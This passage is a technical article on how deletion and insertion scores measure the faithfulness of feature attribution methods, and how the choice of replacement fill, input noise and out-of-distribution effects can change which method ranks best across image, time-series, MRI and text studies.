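# Measuring the faithfulness of feature attributions under input noise, and how deletion and insertion scores can mislead

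## How deletion and insertion scores work, and where noise enters

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Given the model and one input, they return an attribution map, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. The features are pixels or patches in an image, and words in a text. Engineers use these maps to look for bugs and hidden biases in models too complicated to read directly, which only works if the maps are right.

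In a typical image example from *RISE*, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), a classifier found a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The attribution map for "cow" had its high scores on the one black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep. A text classifier might output the probability that a film review is positive. For the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", one would expect a high score for "superb", a negative one for "drags" and roughly zero for "the".

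Eight methods recur in this literature:

- Gradient saliency scores a pixel by the derivative of the class output with respect to it, that is, by how far a tiny change in the pixel would move the output.
- Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model the product is exactly the feature's contribution to the output.
- Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from a reference input, often a black image, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
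- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. The averaging is meant to cancel speckle that comes from sharp local fluctuations in the gradient.
- RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked image.
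- LIME switches random groups of features off and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.
- Grad-CAM adds up the internal activation maps of a convolutional network, weighting each by its average gradient.
- ScoreCAM also adds up activation maps, but takes the weights from the model's output on copies of the image masked with each map.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on a given input. It differs from plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a person would have highlighted. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a map that highlights the road is faithful, but it scores lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

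Measurements of the two properties can also rank attribution methods in opposite orders. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected texts in which people had marked the supporting passages. On film reviews, a network's attention weights (the weights with which it mixes its representations of the words) matched the human markings better than LIME did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, a faithfulness score defined below, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

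A map is stable if it changes little when the input changes little, or when the same method runs twice. LIME samples at random, so its maps can vary even when the input stays the same. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs on one image with visibly different maps. But stability does not imply faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable and worthless, and if a model's behaviour changes sharply between two neighbouring inputs, a faithful map has to change too.

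### The two procedures

Nobody can look up the correct attribution map for a neural network. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by removing the features with the highest scores and watching the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a general procedure for colour images. They replaced 9 × 9 pixel regions one after another, highest score first, with random values, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Their score is the average drop in the output along the way, the "area over the perturbation curve":

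$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x)-f(x_{-k})\Big\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the class in question, $x_{-k}$ is the input after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. A higher score is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran the removal to the end and scored each image separately. Their deletion score works as follows:

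1. Rank the pixels by attribution score, highest first, and record the model's output on the intact image.
2. Set the next batch of top-ranked pixels to a replacement value, here zero, and record the output again.
3. Repeat until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

If the map is good, the output collapses early and the area is small, so lower is better. The insertion score runs the other way. It starts from an emptied version of the image, adds the top-ranked pixels first, and a larger area is better. With $n$ features, and $x_{+k}$ for the emptied input with its $k$ top-ranked features restored, the areas are sums of trapezoids:

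$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{-(k-1)})+f(x_{-k})}{2}\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{+(k-1)})+f(x_{+k})}{2}$$

Some papers take the plain average of the recorded outputs, which gives a slightly different number. Others stop early, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that used only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. "Pixel flipping" usually means deletion or a close variant. Many papers also report insertion minus deletion as a single "overall" score.

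Suppose a photograph of a goldfish has four patches, and an attribution map ranks them head, body, tail, water. The model's output for "goldfish" is 0.90 on the full image and 0 on an empty one. The outputs in between are invented, and every row uses the same replacement value.

| Patches removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, head first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.3125 |
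| Deletion, water first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, head first | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.675 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area in the top row is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.3125, where 0.45 is half the starting value. Removing the water first gives more than double that area, so by this test the map's ranking is much better than its reverse.

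Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, obtained a deletion score of 0.27 for an Integrated Gradients map of an albatross image. They interpreted this as the model no longer recognizing the albatross after about 27% of the pixels were deleted. That interpretation is exact only if the output falls from 1 to 0 in one step, because a gradual decline can produce the same area under the curve.

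Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how an attribution ranks the features. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) rescaled one saliency map to produce versions ranging from diffuse to sharply focused. All the versions had the same deletion and insertion scores, although they looked very different.

An area also means little without a comparison, usually the random-order control, which is the score from removing features in random order. On one set of scene photographs, Samek and colleagues found that gradient saliency did worse than this control. Differences between methods are also often small. For ResNet50, a standard classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which are close enough that their order could change without a large disturbance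 in the test.

### How much insertion adds to deletion

The deletion test described above removes the most relevant features first. It can also remove the least relevant first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) abbreviates the two orders as MoRF and LeRF.

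In the table, the bottom row is the middle row read backwards. With a single replacement value, adding the head to an empty image produces the same picture as removing everything except the head, so insertion and least-relevant-first removal give the model the same inputs and yield the same areas. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) notes the same reversal for texts.

Insertion is less closely related to ordinary deletion, which removes the most relevant features first. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area when both use the same replacement value. But their deletion formula removes the least relevant features first, so the equation restates the fact that insertion reverses that order of deletion. For the usual deletion score, the equation also requires the model to be additive, meaning that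 each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever else is present. Deleting the top $k$ features then lowers the output by exactly as much as inserting them would raise it, and the two areas sum to $f(x)$ plus the output on the emptied input. If those outputs are 1 and 0, the areas sum to 1, and one score can be computed from the other.

In real models, features interact. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the classifier outputs 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. With these two words as the only features, the deletion curve runs 1, 1, 0 and the insertion curve 0, 1, 1. Both areas are 0.75. The ranking looks good on insertion and poor on deletion, though no ranking could do better on either. If the classifier instead outputs 1 only when both words are present, both areas drop to 0.25. So even with one replacement value, the two scores together can show redundancy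 between features that neither would show alone.

In practice, deletion and insertion use different replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues used zero for deletion and started insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They chose blur for insertion because a classifier can mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon, and a blurred canvas creates fewer sharp edges. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so removing the patch barely changes the output. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they mean that a gap between a method's insertion and deletion results may come from the direction of the test, the replacement values, or both.

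*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also argues for preferring deletion, because it begins near the real image, whereas insertion begins far from it, at an arbitrary canvas. This advantage shrinks as deletion proceeds, because deletion also ends at a canvas.

### The same idea for text

DeYoung and colleagues defined the text counterparts. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class and $r$ the set of words that an explanation picks out. Then

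$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing those words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when keeping only those words, and lower is better, despite the name. Suppose the film classifier gives 0.95 to the full sentence about the superb acting, 0.40 to the sentence without "superb" and 0.90 to "superb" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly explained its prediction.

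DeYoung and colleagues average scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid choosing one cut-off, and they also report scores for random orderings. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while random order scored 0.058 and 0.330. When the model itself performs badly, there is little for the test to detect. This happened on a set of articles about medical trials, where attention scored −0.002 for comprehensiveness and random order scored −0.001.

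### Three places for noise

Random noise turns up in this literature in three roles, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| Role | Where the noise goes | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement noise | Into the removed features only, during scoring | The fill |
| Input noise | Onto the whole input, before scoring | The input at which the score applies |
| Smoothing noise | Onto the whole input, while the method builds the map | The explanation |

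The random values that Samek and colleagues put into their 9 × 9 regions are replacement noise. They used random values because a region should count as relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the output, and a single special fill would not establish that. They also repeated each run ten times to average over different fills. At least 84% of the image stayed unchanged throughout.

Input noise affects all features, including those the test has not yet removed. Gan and colleagues' robust insertion and robust deletion scores average the ordinary scores over noisy copies of the input, so they measure how well the explanation performs on noisy versions of an image as well as on the image itself.

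SmoothGrad is the standard example of smoothing noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that maps were clearest when they added noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and averaged the maps from about 50 noisy copies. They judged clarity by eye because they had no ground truth, so their result is at most evidence that smoothed maps are plausible. Whether a smoothed map is more faithful is a separate question, and a deletion test of the map need not include any noise.

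One experiment can use noise in all three ways, by scoring a SmoothGrad map on noisy copies of an image with noise as the fill. If the score then changes, the cause could be a change in the explanation, the input or the scoring method. If a paper reports only that a method is "robust to noise", readers can't tell which of these the researchers varied.

### Why a half-erased input is a problem

Training on ordinary photographs shapes a classifier's output on similar images but puts little constraint on its output for other inputs. A goldfish photograph with a black square over the fish's head is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may be arbitrary. The same is true of a text classifier given the fragment "The plot drags but the acting is".

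This makes the deletion curve hard to interpret. In the worked example, the output fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when a black square replaced the head. The loss of the head may explain the whole drop of 0.40, or the square's hard edges may have pushed the model towards another class. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) mentions "checkerboard" as a class that such fills can trigger. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that lost information and the strangeness of the altered image both lower the output. The curve records only their combined effect. A different fill changes how much each contributes, so the ranking of attribution methods can depend on the replacement value.

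Gomez and colleagues looked for this shift inside a network. They took 100 bird photographs at various stages of deletion and insertion, and plotted the network's internal representations of them alongside those of 500 intact test images. When 40% of an image was blacked out, its representation was already well away from those of the intact images. The representations of blurred images stayed closer. The plot is a two-dimensional projection, which distorts distances, and a displaced representation does not prove that the output is wrong. But the plot is still decent evidence that the test gives the model unfamiliar inputs early on, in the part of the curve where most of the differences between methods arise.

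How unfamiliar the altered images are depends on the model. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 classifiers that were trained differently, filling random regions of the images with the data set's average colour. The standard classifier's output for the correct class fell quickly. The other classifier's training had included heavy artificial distortion of the images, and its output for the correct class stayed high even when much of the picture was missing.

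The removed region can also reveal the class through its shape or position, whatever the remaining pixels contain. This is called mask leakage. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which the model must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, so the test blacks it out, and the position of the black area then reveals the answer. A model that has learned to use this cue will keep its accuracy after the deletion, so the map will get a bad score even though it found the right pixels.

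## How the choice of replacement noise changes which explanation wins

The replacement value can change which attribution method scores best even when out-of-distribution inputs play no part. A linear model shows this most clearly, because its formula holds for every input and we can work out the best possible deletion order in a few lines of arithmetic.

### A linear model whose winner depends on the fill

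Take $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with weights $w=(4,1,2)$ and the input $x=(0.2,\,1.0,\,0.6)$. The three features contribute 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, so the output is 3.0. If we replace a removed feature with zero, the output falls by that feature's contribution. The best deletion order therefore removes feature 3 first because it contributes the most, then feature 2, then feature 1.

The result changes if removed features are instead replaced with random values whose mean is 0.5, such as values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Feature 1 has the value 0.2, so its replacement is usually larger. Its average contribution rises from 0.8 to 2.0, so removing it raises the output by 1.2 on average. Removing feature 2 still lowers the output, by 0.5, and removing feature 3 lowers it by 0.2. The best order is now 2, 3, 1.

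Some tests leave the "removed" features in place and add noise to them. If the noise has a mean of zero, the average output doesn't change, so the expected curve is flat and every feature order gets the same score.

| Fill | Deletion order | Average output after 0, 1, 2, 3 removals | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3, 2, 1 | 3.0, 1.8, 0.8, 0 | 1.37 |
| Zero | 2, 3, 1 | 3.0, 2.0, 0.8, 0 | 1.43 |
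| Zero | 1, 3, 2 | 3.0, 2.2, 1.0, 0 | 1.57 |
| Noise with mean 0.5 | 2, 3, 1 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.3, 3.5 | 2.68 |
| Noise with mean 0.5 | 3, 2, 1 | 3.0, 2.8, 2.3, 3.5 | 2.78 |
| Noise with mean 0.5 | 1, 3, 2 | 3.0, 4.2, 4.0, 3.5 | 3.82 |
| Zero-mean noise, added | any | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 |

Real attribution methods produce these orders. Gradient saliency ranks the features by weight, which gives 1, 3, 2. Gradient times input ranks them by contribution, which gives 3, 2, 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same order as gradient times input if its reference input is zero, but it gives 2, 3, 1 if the reference is 0.5. So gradient times input scores better than the 0.5 version of Integrated Gradients under zero replacement, and worse under noise with mean 0.5.

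The general rule takes two lines. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean of the values that replace feature $i$, and let $d_i=w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the average drop in the output when feature $i$ goes. If $u_1,u_2,\dots,u_n$ is the deletion order, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(x_{-k})=f(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}d_{u_j}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Deletion}]=f(x)-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(n-k+\tfrac12\right)d_{u_k}$$

The multiplier $n-k+\tfrac12$ shrinks as deletion proceeds, because a feature removed early lowers more of the curve. Deleting features in decreasing order of $d_i$, the weight times the difference between the feature and its mean replacement, therefore gives the smallest area. If the replacement adds noise with mean $m$ to each feature, then $\mu_i=x_i+m$ and $d_i=-m\,w_i$, which is zero for every feature when $m$ is zero.

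A linear model is additive, so for a given fill, its average insertion and deletion areas add up to a constant. The order of features that is best for deletion is therefore also best for insertion, and insertion depends on the fill as much as deletion does.

On this model, Integrated Gradients returns $w_i(x_i-r_i)$, where $r$ is the reference input. Integrated Gradients gets the best possible score whenever $r$ equals the mean fill. A researcher who uses black as both the reference and the fill meets this condition, perhaps without noticing.

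The metric can be defended here because each ranking is correct for its own fill value. Replacing a feature with zero measures what it adds compared with a value of zero, and replacing it with 0.5 measures what it adds compared with 0.5. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* makes the related point about gradients that a weight measures sensitivity, so a test of contributions is the wrong test for it. The problem is reporting one fill's ranking as the ranking by faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, cautions that the deletion and insertion curves both depend on the fill.

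### What a sigmoid and the noise variance change

A two-class classifier usually passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns it into a probability. With a fixed fill, this changes the heights of the curve but not the best order, because removing the largest $d_i$ first still gives the lowest sum, and so the lowest probability, after any number of removals.

With a random fill, the spread of the noise matters as well as its mean. Noise of variance $s^2$ in feature $i$ adds variance $w_i^2s^2$ to the sum. When the probability is above 0.5, the sigmoid flattens out towards 1, so an increase in the sum raises the probability less than an equal decrease lowers it. The noise therefore lowers the average probability, and does so most for the features with the largest weights.

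In the example, the sum is 3.0 and the probability is 0.95. Adding zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a single feature lowers the average probability to 0.75 for feature 1, 0.93 for feature 2 and 0.87 for feature 3. The tie from the linear case is gone, and the best order is 1, 3, 2, the same as the order of gradient saliency. If the probability had started below 0.5, the noise would have raised it, and the best order would have been reversed.

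These are averages over many draws of the noise. In the linear version, the same noise in all three features gives the output a standard deviation of about 4.6, which is larger than its starting value of 3.0. A ranking from one draw could easily be due to chance, so it is worth repeating each run, as Samek and colleagues did.

### The two propositions in "Back to the Baseline"

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved two results of this kind for linear models. The first is that, with zero replacement, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all reach the lowest possible deletion score, because they rank the features in the same order. (Occlusion scores a feature by the drop in the output when that feature alone is replaced.) RISE, for example, gives feature $i$ the score $b+\tfrac12(w\cdot x+w_ix_i)$, where $b$ is the model's constant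 term and only $w_ix_i$ differs between features.

According to the second proposition, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal when noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is added to each removed feature, since both return the weights $w$ on a linear model. As stated, this has the wrong sign. The noise has a mean of 0.5, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the output by $\tfrac12w_i$ on average, and the deletion score is lowest when the features with the smallest weights are removed first. In the worked example, saliency's order 1, 3, 2 produces the curve 3.0, 5.0, 6.0, 6.5 and a score of 5.25, while the reverse order scores 4.25.

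Saliency is optimal if the added noise has a negative mean or, equivalently, if the test subtracts noise with a positive mean. The curve is then 3.0, 1.0, 0, −0.5, and saliency scores 0.75, compared with 1.75 for the reverse order (lower is better).

With either sign, the best order depends only on the weights under added noise but on the products $w_ix_i$ under zero replacement, so the metric's best method still depends on the fill. The second proposition does not cover the uniform noise in the paper's experiments, which overwrites pixels instead of adding to them. The rule above applies to that noise, with a mean replacement of 0.5.

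### Rankings on real image classifiers

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used over 2,000 images and 11 replacement values, including black, a random colour, mean and median colours, uniform and Gaussian noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with scrambled frequency components. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed from one replacement value to the next. The ranking was just as unreliable in a test with nine replacement values on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention to mix information between them.

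Insertion rankings on the ResNet50 were much more stable, which the linear theory gives no reason to expect. Picard and colleagues offer an explanation that casts doubt on the score. At each step, they measured how far the model's internal representation of the altered image lay from its nearest neighbour among ordinary images. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the real photograph. Because every insertion run starts on a canvas unfamiliar to the model, the score may favour whichever map produces a familiar image in the fewest steps, and that could be the same map for every canvas.

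This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A deletion curve has much of its area near the intact image simply because the output starts high there. The ranking of methods depends on where their curves separate, which cannot be determined from the 80% figure. Insertion was also less stable on the ViT, so its stability may be due more to the ResNet50 than to insertion itself.

Reporting both insertion and deletion scores does not settle the ranking, because the two can disagree. In a brain tumour study by Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, one of two trained models scored better on insertion and the other scored better on deletion. Subtracting one score from the other did not stabilize the rankings in Picard and colleagues' tests either.

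### Removing information or staying in distribution

A fill should remove the information in the chosen region and leave an image that the model can still process normally. Picard and colleagues measured the first by how far the model's class scores fell as the fill spread over the image, and the second by the same nearest-neighbour distance as before. Among the standard fills, those that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution.

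An image made entirely of fill is often not neutral either. The team gave the ResNet50 eight such images, and the model confidently assigned a class to most of them. Later proposals that try to avoid the trade-off include an image that Picard and colleagues generate separately for each model, and noisy linear imputation, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise.

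An example from chip manufacturing shows how much can depend on this trade-off. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 198 wafer maps to score explanations of four classifiers that recognize defect patterns on silicon wafers. It used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers, to explain the ViT, and Grad-CAM to explain the other three.

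| Classifier and method | Deletion score, zero fill | Deletion score, blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Changing the fill moved the ViT pair from a clear first place to third, and the ResNet18 pair from third to first. Ordinary error bars would not have shown that the ranking could change this way. In a larger run with zero fill and three trained copies of each classifier, the 95% interval was 0.192 to 0.231 for the ViT pair and 0.413 to 0.450 for the next pair. These intervals account for the choice of wafers but not for the choice of fill.

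There is a decent argument for replacing pixels with zero on wafer maps, because zero is the background value and so removes the evidence of a defect. Blur can leave a compact defect partly visible, which penalizes an attribution map that located the defect precisely. Photographs rarely have a value that so naturally represents empty background.

### A reversal when only the noise changes

Most comparisons of fills change the mean and the spread together. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used two fills with the same mean. Their time series were scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One fill was zero, and the other drew random Gaussian values with the mean and spread of the series. The rule for linear models therefore predicts the same winner for both.

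They scored each method by the average gap between two curves, one from removing the least relevant time points first and one from removing the most relevant first. A positive score is good, and a negative one means the ranking did worse than its reverse. The results below are for Wafer, a set of sensor recordings unrelated to the wafer maps above. ResNet and InceptionTime are the two classifiers, and Gradient SHAP is a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over random reference inputs.

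| Method | ResNet, zero | ResNet, Gaussian | InceptionTime, zero | InceptionTime, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.138 | −0.164 | 0.278 | −0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | −0.105 | 0.079 | −0.098 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.050 | 0.084 | 0.050 | 0.177 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.119 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.019 | −0.060 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

On both networks, occlusion was the best method with zero fill and the worst with Gaussian fill. The mean replacement value cannot explain this change, so it must come from the spread or jaggedness of the noise and how the networks respond to it.

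Baer and colleagues suspect that a fill can resemble what a classifier has learned to associate with one class, so that replacing important time points with it would strengthen the prediction for that class. Their results by class fit this idea. On the ResNet, occlusion's Gaussian score is about −0.37 for one class and 0.04 for the other, so nearly all of the damage came from a single class. An average over classes hides this difference and would change if the test set contained the classes in different proportions.

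Random fill does not consistently favour methods that use random sampling to build their maps. Two such methods, Gradient SHAP and SmoothGrad, did comparatively well on Wafer when the fill was random. But in the same study, on the FordA data set with the ResNet, Gradient SHAP fell from 0.072 with zero fill to −0.040 with Gaussian fill, while occlusion stayed first under both.

### Scattered pixels do damage whatever their importance

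Replacing pixels also creates edges, and the number of edges depends on the shape of the removed region. *A Unified Study* used pixel flipping to compare six attribution methods and random masking on ImageNet photographs, filling the removed pixels once with zeros and once with random noise. Early in the test, random masking lowered the class score surprisingly fast compared with the attribution maps, and on the VGG-16 network it beat Grad-CAM. Its advantage faded as more pixels were replaced.

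Of the six methods, gradient saliency and two of its relatives, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet, always beat Grad-CAM and the two other methods that produce smooth maps. The three winners produce speckled maps, so their top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image, as random pixels are, whereas Grad-CAM marks solid patches. Altering thousands of isolated pixels adds fine, high-contrast texture to an image, which can disturb a convolutional network even if no individual pixel mattered. Switching from zeros to random noise did not remove the three methods' advantage.

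A follow-up experiment at least partly separated the effect of the masked pixels' importance from the effect of their scatter. In images of 224 × 224 pixels (about 50,000 in all), it masked $n$ pixels chosen at random from the $N$ that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000. This hybrid lowered the score faster than both Grad-CAM and fully random masking. Its advantage over Grad-CAM was greatest when $n$ was about half of $N$.

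The paper also proves that the hybrid's expected overlap with Grad-CAM's top $n$ pixels is $n/N$. On average, only half of the pixels masked by the halfway point are ones that Grad-CAM would also have masked by then. Anyone could improve Grad-CAM's score by shuffling its top pixels, without learning anything more about the model. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of scatter because, as the paper acknowledges, changing the scatter also changes which parts of the object disappear. Still, an improvement from shuffling is hard to explain if the score measures only importance.

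In the linear model, the fills disagreed, but each was a legitimate way to measure contributions. Here the score rewards a property of the mask that is unrelated to what the model used.

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) had already noted that scattered artifacts from random removal could make attribution methods look no better than chance, so they removed the least salient pixels first.

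*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) tries to estimate the damage from artifacts instead of avoiding it. It assumes that the loss of accuracy is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artifacts. It then applies masks computed from other, randomly chosen images. A borrowed mask has the typical shape of the method's masks but no knowledge of which pixels matter in the current image. Let $F(n)$ be the loss of accuracy from removing a fraction $n$ of the pixels, most important first, and $U(n)$ the loss with the least important first. With a superscript $s$ for borrowed masks, the bound on the artifact part $F_A$ is

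$$F_A(n)\le U(n)+F^{s}(n)-U^{s}(n)$$

The difference $F^s-U^s$ estimates how much more harm the "most important" masks do through their shape than the "least important" masks, whose harm from shape is covered by $U$. Its weak point is the assumption that damage from a mask's shape and damage from the content it removes add together. A network already impaired by speckle may respond differently to the removal of an object's head than it would in an otherwise clean image.

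### Masking attention instead of pixels

In a transformer, a test can remove image patches without choosing a colour to replace them. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Attention masking sets the attention weights on the removed patches to zero, so those patches contribute nothing to the computation. A related technique drops their tokens from the input altogether.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed why this might help. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They then ran a deletion test on four maps for each model:

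- LIME's map for the model under test
- LIME's map for a second copy of the same architecture, trained from a different random start
- LIME's map for a different architecture
- a random map

A working test should rank the model's own map first and the random map at or near the bottom. On the ResNet50 with black patches, all four maps flipped the model's predictions at about the same rate. On a ViT with dropped tokens, the model's own map did best, the second copy's map came next, and the other two flipped few predictions. But the two tests used different models as well as different ways of removing patches, so dropping tokens may not explain all of the improvement.

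In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only how they removed patches. Their model was a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They scaled the scans' intensities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then tried four removal methods: filling patches with "black" (−10), filling them with "white" (+10), filling them with the scan's lowest intensity, and attention masking. Both −10 and +10 are outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM are other methods that use gradients.

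| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order minus Grad-CAM | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

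Under black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order 0.355 (lower is better), with overlapping confidence intervals. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random order. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order 0.512, and every method in the table beat random order.

Grad-CAM's score hardly moved, so most of the change came from the control, where random removal became much less harmful. With three classes, a model that has lost all useful information would score about 0.33 on average. The random-order score of 0.355 with black patches therefore suggests that a few patches anywhere in the scan were enough to ruin the prediction, which left little room for any map to do better than random order.

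A carefully chosen fixed fill value may bring much of the benefit of attention masking, and it also works for networks without attention. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that attention masking is the most principled option, but in their results, filling with the lowest intensity in the scan already separated Grad-CAM from random order by 0.153, close to the 0.176 for attention masking. The biggest improvement came from abandoning a fill value ten standard deviations below the mean.

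The study gives stronger evidence that the fill affects whether a test can tell a map from chance than that the fill changes which map wins. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout shared the top two places throughout, with overlapping intervals. The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier's accuracy was only 0.57. A weak model leaves a deletion test less to measure, although Poolpol and colleagues are right, as a matter of definition, that an explanation should be faithful to a model however well the model performs. The results also come from one architecture and one task.

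Mask leakage is still possible with attention masking, because the remaining tokens carry their positions. If a model was trained only on complete images, an image with half its patches missing may also be as far from its training data as one with black squares.

### The same problem in text

With language models too, the effect of the replacement depends on the model's training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked attribution methods by how much of a text had to change before the model's label flipped, starting with the words each method rated most important. It repeated the ranking with seven ways of replacing words. Four were simple: deleting the word, replacing it with an unknown-word marker, replacing it with a mask marker, and zeroing the attention to it. The other three used a second language model to write a fluent alternative.

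For a classifier fine-tuned on the task, the rankings from all seven replacements agreed well on average over 200 film-review sentences. For an off-the-shelf instruction-following model, the rankings from the three fluent rewrites correlated strongly, but the simple replacements, including zeroed attention, gave low correlations. The study attributes this to out-of-distribution inputs. If so, removing a word inside the attention computation doesn't guarantee an input familiar to the model. The agreement among the rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because similar procedures can share a bias.

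## The view that deletion and insertion scores are sound enough to keep

There is a good case for keeping the scores and reporting them for several fills if the ranking of methods changes with the fill. Deletion and insertion test the model that people use, with its weights unchanged, and they need no human annotations or known correct map. They also take little compute. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, altered 448 pixels per step, so one curve for a 224 × 224 image took 112 runs of the model. This made it feasible to score nine attribution methods on 12 networks with 2,000 images. They left out a test that retrains the networks because it would have taken too much compute at this scale.

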